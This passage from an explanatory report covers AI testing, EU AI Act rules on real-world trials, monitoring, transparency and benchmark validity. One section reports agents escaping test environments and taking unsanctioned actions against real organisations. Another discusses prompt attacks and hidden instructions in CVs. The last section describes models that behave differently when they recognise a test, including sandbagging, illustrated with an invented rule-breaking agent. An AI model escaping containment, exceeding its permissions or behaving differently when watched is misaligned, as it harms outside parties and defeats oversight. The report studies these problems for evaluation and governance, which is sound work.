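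The brief also separates questions that a computer test can answer from those that require watching people at work, such as whether staff over-rely on the tool. Suppose the tool ranks the wrong person first in 15% of cases and staff never overturn a correct ranking. If screeners catch 80% of those mistakes, 3% of decisions go wrong. If they catch only 30%, the error rate is 10.5%. The vendor's accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so the operator can learn how many mistakes its staff catch only by observing them.

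Holmes and colleagues list candidates among the affected groups, but the interviews in their example are with staff and managers, and the sample brief doesn't list candidates as stakeholders. An operator that copied the example could write a thorough brief without hearing from anyone the tool had rejected. The brief also has no pass mark, so management still has to decide how many missed errors it can accept.

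More importantly, the rail operator is hypothetical. Nobody has shown that a real HR department would finish the process, or that the resulting test would catch problems that a simpler one misses. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge this and call for trials under real limits on time, staff and budgets. They also warn that many organisations lack the expertise to run the process, and that the internal documents it relies on are often incomplete or out of date.

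### What Singapore learned by pairing deployers with testers

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participation was voluntary, and the AI applications tested came from fields such as healthcare and finance.

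The pilot's report, published in May 2025, advises organisations to test what matters in their own context, because the context determines which risks deserve attention. It also warns them not to expect suitable test data to exist. A hospital that summarises medical reports, for example, has plenty of reports but probably no summaries that doctors have marked as right or wrong. Producing these takes up the time of the hospital's most expensive staff.

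The report also recommends testing the steps inside the application, since testing only the final output may not be enough. If an assistant retrieves an applicant's file and then summarises it, a job missing from the summary could have been lost at either step, and each step needs a different fix. An outside buyer's lack of access matters most for this kind of testing. The last recommendation is to use language models to grade answers, but with skill and caution, which in practice means having people check a sample of the grades.

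The pilot showed that deployers and outside testers can do this work together. It is weaker evidence about ordinary employers, because the participants volunteered and a public programme found them testers. A shop with one HR employee would not have the staff or budget to follow the same advice.

### Who is better placed to test

The case for having deployers do the testing is that only they know the setting. The rail operator can find out that its screeners are in a hurry, and the vendor probably can't. The case against is that many deployers lack access, skill and money, while a developer already has testers, tools and the model itself.

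Access is probably the least serious of these obstacles. As OMB's rule recognises, an agency can learn a lot about how a product behaves by putting its own cases through it. Diagnosing a failure takes more access, but a buyer deciding whether to use a hiring tool mainly needs to know that it fails. (A vendor can still undermine the result by changing the model the following week, so the buyer should ask for notice of updates.)

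Skill and money are harder to find, particularly for small firms, so it makes sense to share the work. If 50 supermarkets each contributed eight pairs of past applicants, they would have 400 pairs, as many as the shop tool's provider used in its own test. A trade association could hire one tester and report the results separately for school leavers, people returning from career breaks and applicants with foreign certificates. Each supermarket could then weight those results by its own mix of applicants, although the applicants' data would have to be handled lawfully and each group would need enough cases.

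Pooling doesn't help test how managers use the tool's ranking, because one shop's manager may read every application and another's may read three. But this part of the test is also the easiest, since it requires no access to the model and very little statistical skill. A manager's supervisor could slip a few deliberately wrong rankings into a practice round and count how many the manager notices. Developers could supply the practice round with the product, since they know what its mistakes usually look like.

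## Tests on real users and monitoring after release

Managers in a practice round know that nobody will lose a job over their mistakes, so they may behave differently once the tool is in daily use. Actual use is the most representative test, and developers would like some evidence from it before release. The AI Act restricts how they can get that evidence, because a trial on real people can harm those people as much as a finished product can.

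Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the provider places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. But according to the text Osborne Clarke reproduces, the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". A provider can therefore run last year's CVs through an unfinished tool in its own office without any duties under the Act. If a store manager uses the tool to fill this week's vacancies, the exemption probably no longer applies.

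Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether it meets the Act's requirements. Such a test doesn't count as a release if it meets the conditions of Article 57, which covers regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, which covers tests outside them. In a sandbox, an authority supervises development under an agreed plan.

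### A trial in three supermarkets

Suppose the shop tool's provider wants to try it in three supermarkets before launch. Under Article 60, the provider must write a plan that sets out the test's objectives and methods, where and when it will run, and which people it will involve. It must send the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on products. The authority has to approve the test, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise.

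According to the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, the provider must also register the test and sign an agreement with the supermarkets about who does what. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. The authority can inspect it unannounced. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and either reduce the harm immediately or suspend the test. The provider is liable for any damage.

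An authority therefore sees the test conditions before the test begins, which doesn't normally happen with recruitment tools. The provider still drafts the plan and could pick three shops with unusually simple vacancies. An authority with few staff might not notice this within the 30 days.

Two of the safeguards protect applicants but also make the trial less like actual use. The first is informed consent, which participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Suppose a quarter of applicants have foreign school certificates, and 40% of them agree to take part, compared with 80% of everyone else. They would then make up only about 14% of the participants. The provider can correct for this if it knows both shares, but not if the people who refuse also differ in ways it hasn't recorded.

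The second safeguard is that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's output. A supermarket can't easily withdraw a job from someone who has started work, so a cautious provider would have managers choose without the tool and compare their choices with its rankings afterwards. That would measure how often the tool agrees with the managers, but not whether a manager who relies on it stops reading at the tenth-ranked application.

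The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 from the uses in Annex III to products such as medical devices. They also added an article, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, that lets member states allow real-world tests of products covered by another part of Annex I, which includes cars and aircraft. The new article keeps most of Article 60's safeguards but leaves out the one about reversing outputs, presumably because some outputs, such as a car's braking, can't be reversed.

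### Comparison sites, random routing and private previews

Schnurr finds no equivalent of Article 60 for general-purpose models or for systems that aren't high-risk. Developers still test these products on real users all the time. If such a test counts as ordinary pre-release testing, it is exempt from the Act, however many people take part. But if it counts as testing in real-world conditions, the developer loses the exemption and has no regulated alternative, so the Act's full duties may apply from the first test user.

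Another way to lose the exemption is to place the model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply can count. Schnurr describes three common practices that might end the exemption in one of these ways, but does not settle whether they do. The arguments in the table are partly inferences from the definitions.

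| Practice | What the developer learns | Case for exempt testing | Case against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public comparison site, where visitors judge answers from competing models | Which answers people prefer on tasks they choose | The purpose is feedback, and the model isn't on sale yet | Anyone can use the model for real work, even if it is free |
| Random routing, where some users of an existing product get the new version | How the new version handles the product's actual mix of tasks | It is a temporary comparison, and users may have opted in | Users rely on the answers as they would on any others |
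| Private preview for selected organisations | How the model handles specialised work | Few people take part, and they know it is unfinished | A business customer receives a working product |

A developer could argue that none of this is real-world testing, because Article 3(57) covers only tests of a system for its intended purpose, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not have stated one. The developer could also argue that a bare model is not a system, but this argument is weaker, because people who type into a comparison site are using a website built around the model, which looks like a system.

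Random routing is the hardest of the three to describe as laboratory work. If the office assistant's developer sends 1% of requests to a new version, some HR employees will use it to compare applicants, and the applicants won't know. It is also the most informative about the deployment context, because it reproduces each task's share of use without anyone listing the tasks. Out of a million requests, the new version would get 10,000, including about ten from a use that makes up one request in a thousand. But a user who clicks "helpful" hasn't checked whether the assistant chose the better applicant, so the developer would still need experts to mark a sample.

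The other two practices reflect the mix of uses less accurately, because visitors to a comparison site may set puzzles to tell the models apart, and the developer chooses which customers get a private preview.

Schnurr points out that randomly routing some of a high-risk tool's users to an updated version could count as deploying a modified system, which might then need a new conformity assessment. A provider that classifies its own tool as exempt from the high-risk rules avoids both this possible requirement and Article 60, although an authority can later overrule the classification.

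He asks the Commission for guidance on all three practices. He warns that a strict reading could discourage tests that make products safer, and that a loose reading could undermine the Act. A lighter version of Article 60 seems a reasonable compromise for general-purpose models. Developers could notify the AI Office, limit the number of users and the length of the trial, tell participants the version is unfinished, and report serious incidents.

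### Agents that left their test environments

Sometimes tests affect real systems unintentionally. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

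Anthropic later published an assessment finding that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements, had similar trouble with its own tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, the institute ran a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs (about 8%). Some of the activity was directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's agent took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's was also involved, but the two can't be compared without knowing how many runs each had.

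In all these cases, the actual context of the test was wider than the one its designers had defined. They had planned for a closed setting, which amounts to giving every outside system a share of zero in the weighted average. The outside organisations became part of the test without agreeing to it, whereas Article 60 would have required consent from each person taking part in a planned trial. The scores may also be less reliable, since an agent that can reach the internet isn't doing the task the testers meant to measure. Testers therefore need to check what an agent can reach before each run and watch it while it works, instead of relying on the test plan.

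In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had responded by sending both companies requests for information on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

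Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. The decision may slip into January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The investigations would be the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

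Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Those who think it doesn't apply cite the exemption for research and testing. Their argument fits the wording fairly well if the models were unreleased at the time. The companies were testing, and meant to do so in a simulated environment, so they weren't running a real-world test as Article 3(57) defines it.

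The Commission could reply in at least two ways. It could argue that the exemption covers only activity before release, so it wouldn't protect a test of a model already on the market. The Commission would then have to show, for each model, that it was on the market when it was tested. It could also argue that the duties on systemic risk in Article 55 cover development too, and that the Code of Practice applies them throughout a model's life, including before release.

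The second reply is harder to apply to a model that the company never releases, but it gives a more sensible result. If the exemption depended only on the designers' intent, a developer that wrongly believed its test was closed would escape the Act because of that mistake.

### When a developer uses its own model

Developers also use unreleased models for ordinary work. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. He calls it an open question whether the Act covers this internal use, because the text never expressly says so. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and his legal analysis is not binding.

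His first argument for covering it starts from the term "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. A developer that gives an unreleased assistant to its HR staff in Dublin has arguably put it into service. The Act also applies to deployers in the EU and to systems whose output people use there, so it might cover a developer even if the assistant runs on computers in California.

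The main obstacle to applying the EU AI Act to internal use is Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo concludes that the Act covers internal use unless this exemption applies, while Article 2(8) arguably excludes research and testing before internal use.

On that reading, an assistant that ranks applicants in the Dublin office would be covered, since hiring staff isn't scientific research. A model used only in experiments on how neural networks learn would be exempt. A model that helps build its successor is harder to classify, because the work is research but the developer intends to sell the result. The Act's recitals distinguish scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and the exemption for product-oriented research ends when someone puts the system into service.

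The rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market, and a model that never leaves the company may not count as placed on the market. Schnurr explains that, under Recital 97, model duties don't apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the kind that the largest developers are most likely to use internally. Schnurr also finds the conditions vague. A model that sorts support tickets, for example, may become essential to customer service even though no customer uses it.

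A developer's internal use of its AI deserves its own tests because the context differs from the customers'. An agent that works for its developer may have access to the company's code and experiments, and testers would learn little from the chat product about what the agent might do with that access. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of advanced models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

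### What providers can learn after release

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring that actively collects and analyses data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime once it is on sale. Providers must use this data to check whether the system still complies with the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*, the data may come from deployers or other sources, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the risks. The Commission is due to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

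Through tests on real users and monitoring after release, the provider can discover that its stated purpose was wrong about the users. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control, generally for at least six months. Suppose logs from 200 supermarkets show that a fifth of the applications are in Polish. The provider tests the shop tool on such applications and finds that it agrees with managers on only 65% of the pairs. Its expected agreement across all applications is therefore 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 65% = 81%, instead of the 85% in the manual.

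Monitoring can also reveal effects that no supplier could find alone. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says monitoring should cover interactions with other AI systems and software where relevant. In the hospital example, the ward alarm's vendor could watch for a sudden drop in alarms among elderly patients and trace it to the update to another vendor's risk model.

Incident reports are a third source. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, and providers of models with systemic risk have a similar duty. Reporting works well when a device injures a patient, because somebody notices, but less well in hiring, where a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the tool made a mistake.

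If the office assistant from the earlier example isn't high-risk, Article 72 doesn't require its provider to monitor how HR staff use it.

### Why guardrails need updating

Monitoring also matters because attackers respond to a product's defences. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical result by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, which it said shows that "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand every adversarial prompt. Adversarial prompts are inputs written to make an AI system break its rules, and guardrails are the filters and other controls meant to stop them.

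The proof, in Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof. It treats the guardrails as a checker that tries to prove statements about prompts, and runs roughly as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Only finitely many computer programs have a length of *n* bits or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So there are forbidden prompts that no program of that length can print.
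3. Suppose the checker could prove this about a particular prompt. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found that one, and print the prompt.
4. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed amount of code. For large *n*, it is therefore shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement that the checker proved.

So no such checker can establish every true statement about forbidden prompts. But the statement in the proof is about the length of programs, while a guardrail has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, and the proof doesn't connect the two. For example, nobody could get past a guardrail that blocked every prompt, though it would make the product useless.

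NIST's broader conclusion is still plausible for guardrails that let useful requests through, because practical evidence supports it. Vassilev cites research in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. He also notes that current models accept such long inputs that no organisation could test every possible one. This evidence doesn't rule out measuring how well a hiring tool ranks honest CVs.

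NIST recommends that organisations use their own red teams to keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is voluntary, and aims to make attacks take more resources than attackers have. For the shop tool, following it would mean regularly trying new ways to hide instructions in a CV, because applicants may find one that the provider didn't know about when it tested the tool. The old accuracy tests should also be rerun after each update, since a stricter filter might start rejecting honest CVs with unusual layouts.

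### What monitoring cannot see or undo

Monitoring usually detects a harm only after somebody has suffered it. If one in a hundred applicants wrongly rejected by a hiring tool complains, and the provider investigates after five complaints, about 500 people will already have lost a fair chance at a job. The provider can correct the tool, but most of those jobs will have gone to others. For an irreversible harm, such as an epidemic, detection afterwards is too late. A monitor can prevent some harm by blocking actions before they take effect, but the developer then has to test the monitor too.

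Developers also have a limited view of how customers use their systems. Many customers reach a general-purpose system through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests to it. Schnurr thinks it may be impossible for a provider with many such customers to monitor all their uses, and that even a provider with few customers may have little idea how they use its system. A provider can't tell from a request to "compare these two texts" whether the answer will decide who gets an interview. The Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. If customers download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer may see nothing of how they use it.

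Privacy law also limits what providers can monitor, in many cases for good reason. The HR department's prompts contain applicants' names, work histories and sometimes health information, and most applicants would not expect a software company to read them. A specific exception keeps police forces' sensitive operational data out of post-market monitoring. The provider of a policing tool may therefore learn least about the uses that can deprive someone of their liberty.

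Deployers could share counts instead of documents. A supermarket could report how many applications the tool ranked each month, for which jobs and in which languages, and how often managers overrode the ranking. The provider would learn most of what it needs to update the shares of use without reading any CVs. The supermarket would have to leave out very small groups, since a count of one can identify a person. The provider would also still depend on the supermarket to notice uses that don't fit the form's categories.

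## Evidence that tested and actual conditions differ

More realistic testing before release could have revealed some of the problems that monitoring finds afterwards. The best evidence of how much test conditions matter comes from medicine, where researchers have tested the same AI models with and without people using them.

### Adding people to the test

In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026), 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), people using the models did no better than a control group without AI.

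The first figure, about 19 correct answers out of 20, applies to a model that receives a complete, tidy description. Patients have to decide which symptoms to mention and which parts of the answer to believe, so a health service that saw only that figure would overestimate how accurate a symptom chatbot is in use. In the weighting formula, adding people lowered the accuracy within each context, so a tester could not have predicted the result by adjusting the shares of use.

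The study is strong evidence that tests of products for the public should include members of the public, but the two percentages alone don't show what went wrong. People may have left out a symptom, the model's replies may have included too few questions, or people may have ignored a correct answer, and each needs a different fix.

The models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were also old. Newer ones may handle incomplete descriptions better, so the gap of about 60 points can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots.

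In July 2026, Hua and colleagues ran a much smaller test for a related problem in newer models. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message and reveal the danger later. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose. The researchers ran each case once on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

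In nine of the 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about chronic illness or regular medicines. The models did better when a patient opened with "chest hurt", which sounds alarming. A test made up of obvious emergencies would therefore have missed most of the problem.

The researchers then repeated the runs with a short standing instruction to ask questions first, and the early advice no longer appeared in any of the 12. A hospital could build such an instruction into its chatbot, but someone using a general assistant at home may not have one. A tester has to decide which situation to reproduce.

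The test was small, with only 12 runs (four cases on each of three models), and involved no real patients. The models also scored higher for doing what the instruction asked, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Early advice isn't always dangerous, and even without the instruction, the models corrected a patient's risky plan in eight of nine runs. The results show that newer models can still start from a wrong assumption, but they don't show whether members of the public now do better with these models than the participants in the larger study did.

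A large study of a product built for a narrower task had better results. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guides people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe.

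This suggests that developers can improve the interaction by designing for it. But participants answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so it couldn't measure whether their appointments went better. All three groups also used AI, so there was no comparison with people who didn't. A developer therefore couldn't use these results to claim that the agent helps people diagnose themselves.

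Better answers may also fail to improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI.

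After statistical adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that the AI was useless. So few treatments failed in either group that even a useful tool might have made no measurable difference. Still, a clinic that wants fewer failed treatments learns more from this trial than from a score on medical exam questions, because the trial measured treatment failure in working clinics.

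### The same case in a different format

A test can also make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer health assistant, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the test's format may account for much of this figure. The test required the model to choose one of four letters, rely only on the message and ask no questions, which is not how people normally consult a chatbot.

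Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested five models on an asthma emergency. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When these three models could answer in their own words, they recommended emergency care every time. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats.

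The researchers then ran all 60 of the original study's reference cases through six models, and the results supported more natural tests less clearly than the earlier findings did. The last column covers only the four cases that were unambiguous emergencies.

| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Correct in all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original structured text | One of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
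| Everyday wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Everyday wording | One of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |

The most natural format had the worst results, and the scoring explains much of this. The original scale had one category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and another for going to the emergency department now. Every free-text answer scored as not urgent enough had recommended same-day care, which falls between the two, and the language models used as graders put it in the less urgent category. A scale with a same-day option would have produced a different headline figure, although a doctor might still object to a patient with severe asthma waiting until later that day.

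Sixty percent of the free-text answers to the emergency cases told patients to seek more urgent care if they noticed a particular sign. In a real conversation, the patient could have checked for the sign and replied, but the test ended after one message.

None of this refutes the original study. Its 51.6% figure came from 33 of 64 responses to four emergencies, each presented in 16 variations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one variation of each emergency and didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. Some of the variations were also realistic. Hua and colleagues note that when family or friends played down the symptoms, the recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Family and friends do this in real life, so a test that left it out would miss part of the deployment context.

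The two studies show that changing how the patient writes and how the model is allowed to answer can produce very different failure rates for the same illnesses. They don't show that realistic tests consistently raise or lower scores. The ARIA pilot's results were also mixed, with one application scoring worst on fixed prompts and others scoring worst in tests with people.

Testers can at least state the limits of their results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on questions about breathing problems, without involving users. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. The researchers restrict their findings to the prompts, model settings, interfaces and period they tested. A company that reported only that GPT-5.5 did best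 would omit the safety errors and the limits of the test, which a hospital most needs to know.

### What developers publish about their tests

A buyer can judge whether a test resembles its own setting only if someone has described the test, and such descriptions are uncommon for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23.

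Only four agents had their own system card, a document that describes how a product works and how its developer tested it. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although a case study in the same paper counts only two. Developers of the other agents often relied on documents about the underlying model, but an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does.

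This gap matters for employers because developers advertise 11 of the 30 agents for automating work in departments such as HR, sales and IT. Developers of business platforms mostly documented legal compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no methods or results. Even full results from such a security test would not show whether an agent rejects good applicants.

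However, a developer that disclosed no testing may still have tested its agent carefully and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" separately from confirmed absence, and they relied on public documents and companies' replies without testing the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index can therefore show what an ordinary buyer could have learned at the end of 2025, but not how much testing took place.

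Developers of general-purpose models publish more, but often leave out details that another tester would need. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
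| Risk tests done before release, with results at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Without knowing that overlap, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer in training.

The index also shows that outsiders know little about actual use. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about the kinds of use. Anthropic has published an analysis of one million consumer conversations, which helps estimate the mix of consumer tasks but not how one customer's HR department uses the model. For most models, then, outsiders can't work out the shares of use that the weighting formula needs, and neither can some developers.

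Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall came from companies that stopped disclosing things they had disclosed earlier. Harder questions and less cooperation could also have lowered the average. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

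Outside researchers describe their tests of AI's social effects much more fully than developers do. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The grades covered seven topics, including bias and unequal performance across groups, and ran from 0 for no mention of a test to 3 for enough detail to understand it. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

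How the researchers collected sources probably exaggerates this difference. They found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a paper that ignored bias was unlikely to turn up in the search for bias, whereas a developer's release report got a zero for every topic it left out. The low average for developers is still informative, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI.

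Reuel and colleagues graded how fully reports described their tests, not how good the tests were. They also studied models separately from any product, because testing a product requires knowledge of its setting that model developers often lack. Even a report with a perfect grade would therefore give a supermarket no evidence about its own applicants.

Their ten interviews with people at model developers give possible reasons why some topics go unreported. One interviewee said the company plays down bias in the current political climate, and another said firms avoid environmental results that could make them look bad. Ten people can't represent the industry, but their answers suggest that a developer may leave a context out of its published tests for reasons unrelated to how many people it affects.

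### What benchmarks measure

A fully described test can still measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. The experts checked whether each benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, was a good measure of the ability it was supposed to test. Researchers call this construct validity.

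Most benchmarks (78.2%) defined the ability they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something experts disagree about, such as "harmlessness", or something with no clear definition. That means about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that two tests of "reasoning" measure the same thing.

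A benchmark isn't necessarily flawed because it relies on a contested definition. People disagree about what makes a good employee, and a benchmark for hiring tools can't resolve that disagreement, but its developers can state which definition they used.

The benchmark tasks often differ from ordinary work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had constructed for testing. About 12% took all their questions from whatever data was easiest to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so a small lead on many of these benchmarks may be due to chance.

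Even an exam written for people can be a misleading test of an AI model. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it won't predict how the model handles the large, awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

Constructed tasks let researchers isolate one skill, control the difficulty and check the answer, which is hard to do with a real hiring decision. The review shows that most benchmarks differ from actual use, but not how accurately their scores predict performance in that use. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same model in both settings, and just under a third of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic one.

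When two reviewers read the same article for the review, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covers published research up to 2024, so developers' private tests and more recent benchmarks may be better or worse.

### Whether organisations run the tests they owe

There is much less evidence on whether organisations carry out the tests that rules require. The EU's testing duties for recruitment systems haven't begun, so no organisation can have breached them. The most direct evidence that US federal agencies complied with M-25-21's testing requirement would be a count of the high-impact systems they tested by the April 2026 deadline.

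Such a count could easily mislead. Suppose an agency has 100 AI systems that influence decisions about people. It decides that 60 aren't high-impact, waives the test for another ten and tests the remaining 30. It could truthfully report that it had tested every system that needed a test, though it had tested only 30 of the 100. A useful inventory would list all three groups and describe the conditions of each test, because an agency can meet a deadline by testing a system on 50 easy cases.

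Surveys of private deployers have a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with agents in mid-2025. This indicates roughly how many companies might need to test an agent, but not how many have tested one. Even if a survey asked companies whether they had tested their agents, one might answer "yes" after trying ten prompts and another after a six-month trial.

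Research on a different promise shows how easily people can mistake silence for a broken one. Wan and colleagues cite Wang and others (2025) on 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to take security measures. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about protecting their models from theft. In the 2025 transparency index, which covers a partly different group, eight of 13 companies described their measures, some because they were asked to for the index. Some of those companies may well have had the measures all along.

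Legal duties may still affect how much testing happens. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If this is common, a customer that needs a test with no commercial benefit to the developer, such as a check of how a tool treats people returning from career breaks, will probably have to demand it in a contract or wait for a law to require it.

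### When a model recognises a test

All these comparisons assume that the model responds the same way to the same conditions, whether or not it is being tested. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite research showing that language models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. A model might follow its rules more carefully in a test, or do worse on purpose (sandbagging).

Even a small change of this kind could undermine a safety result. Suppose an office agent follows its employer's rules in 99% of tasks when it recognises a test and in 90% when it doesn't. It recognises 80% of test tasks as tests, but mistakes only 5% of its ordinary work for one. (All these figures are invented.)

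- In the test, it follows the rules 0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 90% = 97.2% of the time.
- At work, it follows them 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 90% = 90.5% of the time.

The agent breaks the rules more than three times as often in actual use as in testing, even if the tester has every user, task and tool right. Running more of the same tests would only make the tester more certain of the wrong figure.

Testers therefore have to make the surroundings realistic as well as the task. A test mailbox for the inbox agent that rejected 280 applicants, for example, might contain 300 CVs that all arrived in the same minute, and no unrelated messages such as newsletters or half-finished conversations. The agent could infer from this that nobody will receive its emails. A copy of an old mailbox would be more convincing, provided the employer may lawfully use the messages and replaces the applicants' names with believable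 ones.

An agent might score lower in the realistic mailbox because it recognised the artificial one as a test, or because real mailboxes are messier and harder to work with. A tester can separate these explanations by keeping the messages identical and changing only the clues that this is a test, for example by telling the agent in half the runs that it is an exercise. If the agent rejects applicants without permission in 2% of those runs and 10% of the others, difficulty can't explain the difference. Equal rates would be less conclusive, since the agent might have recognised the test in both halves.

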